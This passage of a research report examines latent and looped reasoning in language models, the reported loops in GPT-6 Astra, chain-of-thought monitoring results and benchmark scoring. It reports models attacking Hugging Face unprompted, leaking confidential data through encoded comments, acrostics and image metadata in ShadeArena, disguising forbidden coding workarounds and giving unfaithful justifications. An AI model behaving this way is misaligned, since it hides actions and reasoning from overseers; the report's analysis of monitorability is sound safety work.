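The new abstract tokens start as random numbers, so the model has to learn a use for them. The researchers first show it a question, a written solution, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. They block the answer from attending to the written solution but let the abstract tokens attend to it, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the abstract tokens. They then train the model to produce abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, they use reinforcement learning to reward the abstract sequences that lead to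 good answers.

The table compares this with models that Ramji and colleagues trained to reason in words. The token counts include the answer:

| Model and test | Written reasoning | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.6% with 1,671 tokens | 90.8% with 144 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 91.2% with 1,523 tokens | 89.8% with 141 tokens |
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B), MATH-500 | 73.8% with 1,587 tokens | 74.4% with 153 tokens |
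| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 51.5% with 1,382 tokens | 50.5% with 174 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 25.6% with 9,343 tokens | 24.4% with 3,438 tokens |

The savings are impressive, but the accuracy gains are smaller than the table might suggest. Before this training, Qwen3-8B already scored 82.4% on MATH-500 when prompted to reason step by step. Ramji and colleagues also left Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode off, so they didn't compare abstract tokens with the long chains of a full reasoning model. On AIME, the hardest test, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract. The rest must be ordinary text, so the model probably still worked through these problems in words.

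The abstract tokens do seem to carry information. Shuffling them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about where it had started. Shuffling written reasoning caused a similar drop.

For this design, the token count is still a good measure of arithmetic, since 144 tokens take about a twelfth as much arithmetic as 1,671. But a reader can't divide the abstract tokens into steps or tell what any of them means. Sheffield and colleagues' rule excludes newly invented tokens, so the whole abstract chain counts as unreadable.

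### The full-bandwidth transformer: a second channel beside the text

Wang and colleagues keep the written text and send activations back alongside it. After writing each token, their model combines that token with the activations from its top layer, and the combination becomes the next input:

input = (W₁ × activations) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token).

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The token thus determines how much of each transformed activation reaches the bottom layer. If a transformed activation is 2.0 and the token's multiplier for it is 0.25, the bottom layer receives 0.5.

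Training such a model is awkward because each input depends partly on the top layer's result for the previous token. An ordinary transformer needs only the tokens, which are already known, so it can train on every position of a text at once. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the network several times. The first run is ordinary, and each later run uses the activations from the run before, shifted along by one position. To save computation, they spend the first 75% of training on ordinary single runs. When the remaining training used only two runs, the model became unstable over long texts, but using three runs for 3% of the training fixed this.

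The experiments used models with about a billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens and instruction tuning, the best version scored 73.1% on GSM8K. An ordinary model scored 68.4% with the same data and 70.1% with a trillion tokens. On the HumanEval programming tasks, the scores in the same order were 48.8%, 44.9% and 50.0%. Generating each token takes less than 1% more computation, although the best version also reads the prompt twice. Training took about 1.5 times as much computation because of the repeated runs, so the method mainly reduces the data needed.

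The model also often wrote shorter reasoning when given no examples to follow. This effect weakened after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from models that had to put everything into words.

This model's output looks like any other text to an outsider. A reader can still use the token count to work out the number of forward passes and, almost correctly, the amount of arithmetic. But the text no longer has to contain every intermediate result the model uses later, and a reader cannot tell what is missing. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes monitoring harder and suggest developing probes that read the activations.

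The trained model may not use this freedom much. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild its stored activations from the text alone, using a few runs over the whole text. Three runs reproduced the model's top prediction at 99.88% of positions. A result can return from the top layer to the bottom only twice in three runs, so three should not have been enough if the model had been building long hidden chains. The test covered only four answers, averaging 420 tokens, from a small model.

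### Do models use their hidden steps, and can anyone read them?

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies Coconut and a related method called CODI. A CODI model also feeds activations back as inputs, but it learns by matching the activations of a version that reasons in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, with six hidden steps in each model.

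Researchers first cut the hidden reasoning short to see whether the answers changed. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words or use hidden steps, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic tests, Coconut's hidden steps gave no advantage over immediate answers, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the idea that these models need their hidden steps to search the options in parallel. The models might still do some searching as they read the question.

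On grade-school mathematics, however, the models did need some of their hidden steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They converted each step's activations into the ten most likely tokens and looked for a known correct solution among them. One problem asks how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. A Coconut model's hidden steps contained 30, then 40, then 70, matching the solution 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

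When the models answered correctly, this search found a full solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches were not just luck. The success rate depended on letting the search take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the best model's rate fell from 93% to 65%, and the other three models' rates fell to between 8% and 17%. Those three models generally stored the results of their calculations but not the numbers that went into them.

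An overseer usually won't have the correct solution to compare against. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that guesses which calculation a hidden step represents, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the step changes as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the method recovered a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. It worked much less often on wrong answers, which an overseer would most want to understand.

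These results may not hold for larger models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's share changed by no more than 8. The problems were also simple sums, whose intermediate results are easy to recognise because each fits into a single token. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the study of both methods to a 4-billion-parameter model, which is still small.

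How the models learned to reason may matter more than their size. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their hidden steps resemble written ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their method may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning during initial training, as Huginn and Ouro do.

### What looped models do in each loop

In principle, looped models give researchers more to examine, because every loop produces activations they can read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an answer will be correct, and reports that in Huginn this becomes easier with more loops.

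The content of the reasoning is harder to recover. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that converted Huginn's activations into words. The results varied from layer to layer and showed no clear chain of thought. Ouro's activations were easier to convert.

Olszowiec and colleagues then examined eight looped models, with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters, loop by loop. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer reached their final prediction in the first loop. Huginn's predictions settled more gradually, with 33% final after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The models did not change their predictions noticeably more often on harder competition mathematics problems. The one exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the average number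 of changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

Extra loops can also lower accuracy. Ouro was trained with four loops. When the smaller version ran with six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a mathematics problem fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. This test doesn't measure how well the model solves problems.

The number of loops can therefore overstate useful computation, just as the number of tokens can. But most tokens in any answer are easy to predict, and the 11% to 24% that settle later may include the ones that required reasoning. Early settling may also explain why Ouro's intermediate states agree better with its final output than a written chain of thought does. Zhu and colleagues argue that this agreement makes Ouro's hidden reasoning more faithful, but if most predictions hardly change after the first loop, the agreement is weak evidence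 of how the model reached its answer.

### Why developers want these designs

Written reasoning is slow, and it takes up memory because the model has to store activations for every token it writes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that this memory use grows with each written token or continuous thought, while repeating layers does not lengthen the context. Looped models also have fewer weights to store, which suits phones and other small devices. Geiping and colleagues add that looped models can learn from ordinary text, without a collection of worked solutions, and might capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

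Loops don't increase how much knowledge a small model can store. Zhu and colleagues estimate that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, and that loops only improve how well models combine that knowledge.

### What has held them back

Training has been the main obstacle. Geiping and colleagues' first large run failed because the model produced the same activations for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. Without its staged training, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, lower than when answering immediately. Raising the number of thoughts per step from two to three also made its training unstable. One likely cause, according to *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), is that the bottom layer learned to read the numbers that represent words but receives the top layer's activations,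 which are a different kind of input.

Many of these methods also still need written reasoning as training data. *MUX* (2026), a more recent method of reasoning in activations, assumes that every training question comes with a written solution. To train a model to reason this way about new kinds of problems, a developer would first need a person or another model to solve them in words.

Feeding activations back also makes training more sequential. A Coconut model with six thoughts needs seven forward passes in sequence for each training example, while an ordinary model needs one. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem for the full-bandwidth transformer, because developers often have to calculate how likely the current model is to write a text that another version produced. An ordinary transformer can do this for the whole text at once, but the full-bandwidth transformer has to go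 token by token to get an exact result. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel runs give a close approximation, though they haven't yet tested it in reinforcement learning.

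## Why did unwritten reasoning increase in 2026, and what part did GPT-6 Astra play?

Until September 2026, most public evidence on looped transformers came from research models with a few billion parameters. Then a press report claimed that OpenAI had used the design in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Tests soon showed that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models. The loops are a plausible explanation, but OpenAI's research suggests that its models' much-improved ability to predict text also contributed.

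### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the loops cover only part of the network.

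Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July when several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

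Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops, and he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the use of loops so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI has not yet published them.

Astra still writes a chain of thought, and any loops would add computation before each token in that chain. Some of the coverage made the change sound more drastic than it was. Kahn, for example, writes that a looped transformer's only readable output is its final answer.

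### What the depth figure rules out

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra does not do long stretches of reasoning entirely in activations, because that would make it many times deeper than GPT-4. A factor of two is closer to the effect of running every layer twice, or half the layers three times.

Pachocki's upper limit for Astra is also about the depth that a conventional transformer would have reached through ordinary scaling. Sheffield and colleagues' growth rate for open-weight models, a factor of 1.22 per year, gives an increase of 1.22^3.5, or about 2 times, over the three and a half years between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra.

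However, Pachocki did not say how he measured depth. If he counted only layers and loops, the figure would not include any extra depth from loops sharing stored activations. No public evidence shows that Astra's loops do this, but the figure is consistent with it.

Depth also sets only an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, so Astra could do much more unwritten reasoning than a conventional 2026 model without being any deeper.

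### Monitoring Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, two days after the press report. It states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from tests under ordinary conditions, in which OpenAI did not change the signals available to the monitor or push the model to evade it.

Most of these tests come from a suite that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced in December 2025. After Astra finishes a task, OpenAI asks another model, called the monitor, a question about Astra's behaviour. In some tests, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict whether Astra's output has some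 property, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see:

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with Sol |
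|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a narrower gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Comparing chains of similar length helps distinguish whether Astra might write less or might reveal less in the same amount of text. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from shorter chains that omitted or weakened the evidence, including many that were empty or nearly empty. At medium effort, Astra wrote substantially less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

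The individual tests show where length is not the whole explanation:

| Test | Gap at longer matched lengths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Largely closes | Astra was no worse even in short chains, once OpenAI left out the empty ones |
| ShadeArena (hidden side tasks) | Largely closes | A small gap remained in short chains |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Largely closes | In short chains, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint |
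| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Remains | The change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an independent-looking justification |
| Destructive Actions | Remains | As for Patient Opinion |

In the last two tests, Astra's reasoning had the same fault as the unfaithful answers in hint experiments. In the other three tests, getting Astra to write more would recover most of what the monitor lost.

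Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was more open about what influenced it. In Patient Opinion and a science test with encoded hints, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In ShadeArena, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding what it leaked. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

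Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI required only three positive examples to report a result, and Sol's lower score on an action test about asking for consent came mainly from two missed cases. Sol may also interpret reasoning in its own style more accurately than Astra's, which would widen the gap. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single test because its main cause, shorter reasoning chains, does not depend on the monitor's judgement.

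Short chains of thought matter more if a model can do difficult work without long ones, and OpenAI found that Astra can now do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought. Some of these tasks require Astra to answer immediately with a number, so it cannot move its working into a tool call or the final answer. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning.

In tests before release, summarised in the card, the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon in competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It later reported a figure of about 40 minutes. It also found that Astra's written reasoning is more compressed than Sol's and contains more unclear phrases, although people can generally still follow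 it.

### Better prediction, less need to write

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist gave three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) also makes them much more capable without written reasoning.

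Developers measure progress in pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss.

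Lower loss is likely to bring more unwritten reasoning, because during pretraining the model has to predict each token without first writing out any steps. If a text reads "17 boxes of 24 pens, or 408 pens in all", a model can predict "408" confidently only if it multiplies the numbers internally. People leave out many such steps when they write, so a model that learns to fill them in will predict text better.

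The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026. The company published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Seven months at the faster rate lowers the loss about as much as the previous four years did.

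Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from written reasoning and from training done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the drop in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large.

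The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between earlier and later models. The change could affect the flat part of the curve, but it happened too early to explain a sudden fall in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

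On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of what makes reasoning harder to monitor at each stage of a model's development. It used two indirect measures, no-CoT capability and controllability. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should look like, and it worries developers because a model that can shape its reasoning at will might also be able to disguise it.

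| Factor | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | More no-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | More no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The two measures may also be connected. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose along with its no-CoT capability, and that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models.

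Outside researchers have found a similar link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity reliably lead to finished models that can do more without a chain of thought. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a model-written summary of that post, reports that the evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models, which would mean the link is not limited to OpenAI's models.

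A correlation across models does not prove that better prediction causes the change, because newer models also tend to be larger and trained with better data and more reinforcement learning. But the explanation fits what pretraining rewards, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its own study.

By a rough calculation, pretraining could produce a jump as large as Astra's. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about three doublings. Ward and colleagues found that no-CoT time horizons had been doubling about once a year, and OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year for most of the years since GPT-3.5. If each fall of that size brings one doubling, three doublings need a fall of about 0.07, which takes five or six months at the 2026 rate. The two trends come from different sets of models and tests, so the calculation shows only that the size of the jump is not by itself evidence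 of a new architecture.

### What the architecture may have added

A better test for an effect of architecture is whether Astra can do more without written reasoning than its perplexity would predict. draganover argues that architectural improvements can raise this capability further, and gives Astra's reported loops as an example.

According to Barlark, the post fits a trend to the models before Astra, and Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above that trend on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is about 8 standard deviations above the trend on another. OpenAI's trend line includes Astra, so Astra appears to lie close to it. Leaving Astra out is the fairer test because an unusual point pulls a fitted line towards itself.

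A standard deviation here is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line. If they usually miss it by about 3 percentage points, 6.6 standard deviations is about 20 points. The figure can be large because Astra is exceptional or because the earlier models happened to lie very close to the line. With perhaps a dozen earlier models, the second possibility is hard to dismiss. A machine-written summary is also a weak source for exact values. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is further from the trend than its predecessor.

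Even if the gap is real, loops may not be the cause. Astra may have trained on more mathematics or on some of the test problems, or other undisclosed changes may have helped. The relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning may also not be linear at perplexities lower than researchers had seen before.

OpenAI's statements about architecture are less contradictory than they seem. Pachocki told critics that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was quite confident architecture did not explain the changes in controllability. Neither statement rules out an effect of architecture on no-CoT capability. The November study, which Pachocki co-authored, says that some architectural changes increase it.

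Architecture and pretraining are also not fully separate causes. If loops help a model predict text, they lower its perplexity, so a comparison at equal perplexity would leave out that part of their effect and understate what they contributed. A direct test would train two models, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and measure how much each can do when it must answer immediately.

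OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have established that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than Sol can. OpenAI's researchers answered the report by saying they had limited the loops in Astra, so the model very likely uses them. It is reasonable to infer from the November study and Astra's apparent distance above the trend that loops account for part of the increase, but no public evidence shows how large that part is.

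### How large a step?

Greenblatt's concern depends only partly on Astra's architecture. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as saying that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he calls extremely concerning. Later measurements support his claim about this ability, but they give less support to the idea that the loops are its main cause, and his strongest statement was about the report of a new architecture.

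Pachocki's immediate worry was that other companies might abandon readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI had done so to gain an advantage. TNW quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He and Greenblatt agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both had signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper asking developers to protect and report on monitorability.

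In his essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable, and secondarily to prevent copying. He now expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI warns that similar declines in future model generations would soon leave it much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

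Others regard Astra as a small step but worry about the precedent. Hashim calls it a very small but potentially significant move towards neuralese, and reports that some researchers think no company should weaken monitoring even slightly to improve performance. Several experts told Kahn they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

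The precedent Astra sets is a stronger objection than its depth alone. A model whose depth has been doubled once still needs to write out long chains of work, but each further doubling reduces that need, and there is no obvious technical point at which a company should stop.

A rule against loops would leave the other cause, falling perplexity, in place. By Barlark's account, the LessWrong post concludes that stopping the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably require developers to stop lowering perplexity, and that even this might not be enough, because other changes can also increase unwritten reasoning. Developers have strong reasons to keep lowering perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and describes loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will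 be after pretraining. Lower perplexity makes a model more useful, but it also tends to reduce how much of its work the model needs to write down.

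## How should evaluations account for reasoning that step counts miss?

Tests that limit or compare models by visible counts, usually of tokens, agent turns or actions, become harder to interpret as models do more internal computation for each token they write.

Equal token budgets can give models unequal resources. If every model is allowed 10,000 tokens per problem, one that runs every layer twice gets twice the arithmetic and twice the depth between tokens. The overhead from wordiness also varies about ninefold between models, so a tight budget may stop one model halfway through a solution that another would have finished. The resulting ranking reflects writing style and computation per token as well as ability. Equal budgets work better for comparing prompts or settings on a single model, as long as the number of times it runs its layers stays fixed.

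A limit on turns restricts how often an agent can act, but not how long it can think before acting. Under a 20-turn limit, one agent might write 500 reasoning tokens in total and another 600,000. Such limits favour deliberation over learning by trial and error. In safety testing, a turn limit caps the number of chances an agent has to do damage, but the agent can still work out a long plan within a single turn.

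### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so the player can think for as long as it likes.

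The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines an action as a move that affects the game, which excludes "tool calls, reasoning steps, or retries within the model itself". *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes internal computation in the benchmark as "zero-cost". Restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

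For each level that a model completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, ranked those who finished a level by their number of actions, and took someone near the middle, such as the third of five. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. The formula above is the official scorer's, as given in *VISTA* (2026). The benchmark's own paper prints a version that applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% and contradicts the paper's stated maximum of 115%.

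Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for an unfinished level by being very efficient on the others. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since by then it could earn at most 4% for that level.

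Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that takes 20 actions and writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before each one scores 100%. A model that takes 40 actions and writes 50 tokens before each one scores 25%, although it writes only 2,000 tokens in total and the first model writes 100,000.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the score penalises brute force, because a model that blindly tries many moves uses too many actions. But the penalty applies only to moves in the real game. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that let it run code, and the model wrote simulations of the games and programs to search them. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' patrols and a third to check those predictions against the game. A search program can try thousands of moves in simulation without adding to the action count. A model without tools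 can do some of this searching in its hidden reasoning.

The score is still a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs to learn a game, and people's silent thinking doesn't count against them either. But *ARC-AGI-3* goes too far when it presents action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk. With OpenAI's preferred test setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It therefore needed less interaction with the games than a typical player, but action counts don't measure how much computation it did between moves.

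### Why GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2 without naming the test setup. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score only with a special setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

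The setups use different harnesses, which are the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the notes in the model's visible reply carry over to the next turn, but its hidden reasoning doesn't. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning too, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

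Neither harness counts reasoning as an action, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the gap. The likely explanation is memory, because a model that has worked out a game's rules in hidden reasoning may have to work them out again before its next move unless it also wrote them in its reply.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness of the time, the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Much of the text in the original runs was probably repeated work, so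 anyone judging by token count would have concluded that the model reasoned more in the lower-scoring runs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra at every effort setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
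| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

The highest effort setting cost the least with both harnesses. Astra probably took fewer actions when it reasoned longer before each one, and every action adds a charge for rereading the game's history.

In the bottom row, Astra did better at "none" than at "low" with the Standard harness, perhaps because it put its working into the visible reply, which the harness kept. It is unclear how much hidden reasoning Astra did at "none", since OpenAI has said it has no plans to let customers turn Astra's reasoning off. If "none" did turn it off, preserved thoughts can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the cause must be compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation.

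OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over which setup was fairer. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores use one standard approach for every provider so that comparisons are fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and says they answer different questions.

A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's interface will learn more from the adapter score. The Standard harness is better for comparing providers, but even though it uses the same software for every model, it puts a model that keeps its plans in hidden reasoning at a disadvantage against one that writes them in its replies.

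Mixing the two kinds of score is a clear mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing Sol's official 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% makes the improvement look much larger. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score.

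### Money, time, tokens and human effort

Testers can report other measures alongside the score, such as the cost of a run. This cost includes the repeated reading of long conversations, and hidden reasoning if the provider bills for it. ARC Prize calculates costs from public prices, so a price cut makes a model look more efficient even if its computation hasn't changed. Extra loops may raise the provider's own costs, but if the price per token is fixed, a customer pays the same for an answer of a given length whether the model uses 4 loops or 32.

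Comparing the cost with a person's is harder still. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, and estimates that the energy their brains used per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much as a person based on pay and about 500,000 times as much based on energy, though the second comparison sets a full commercial price against the cost of energy alone.

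A spending limit can also cut short runs by the models that reason most. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, yet all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, the scores would have depended partly on OpenAI's prices.

Elapsed time can reflect computation that leaves no text. Loops and latent steps have to run one after another, so they make a response slower if everything else stays the same. Other factors rarely stay constant outside a controlled test. Server load and hardware affect the time, speculative decoding shortens it, and ten parallel attempts may take little longer than one. ARC Prize found that Astra's adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster than its standard runs, a difference that comes from the harness. Time is most informative when testers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

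Reporting token counts alongside results at each effort level shows how much a model gains from writing more. These counts include hidden reasoning if the provider counts it accurately, but they miss any extra work done per token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The new models may repeat themselves less, or they may do more of the work in their activations, and token counts can't show which. The difference may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to anyone who plans to monitor the reasoning, because work done in the activations doesn't appear in the text.

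METR's time horizons measure the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. Hidden reasoning doesn't distort this measure because it doesn't count the model's own computation, but that also means a time horizon can't show whether the model solved a task with a page of readable reasoning or none. Testing each model with and without written reasoning would help. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. GPT-6 Astra solved 55% of these puzzles without written reasoning and 95% with it, so it can do work that takes people roughly five minutes and leave no readable trace.

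None of these measures can replace the others, and most of the confusion over Astra's scores came from missing details about the test. A useful report would state:

- the model version and effort setting, with the average number of reasoning tokens used and how much it varied
- what the harness kept between turns, including hidden reasoning, and how it shortened long conversations
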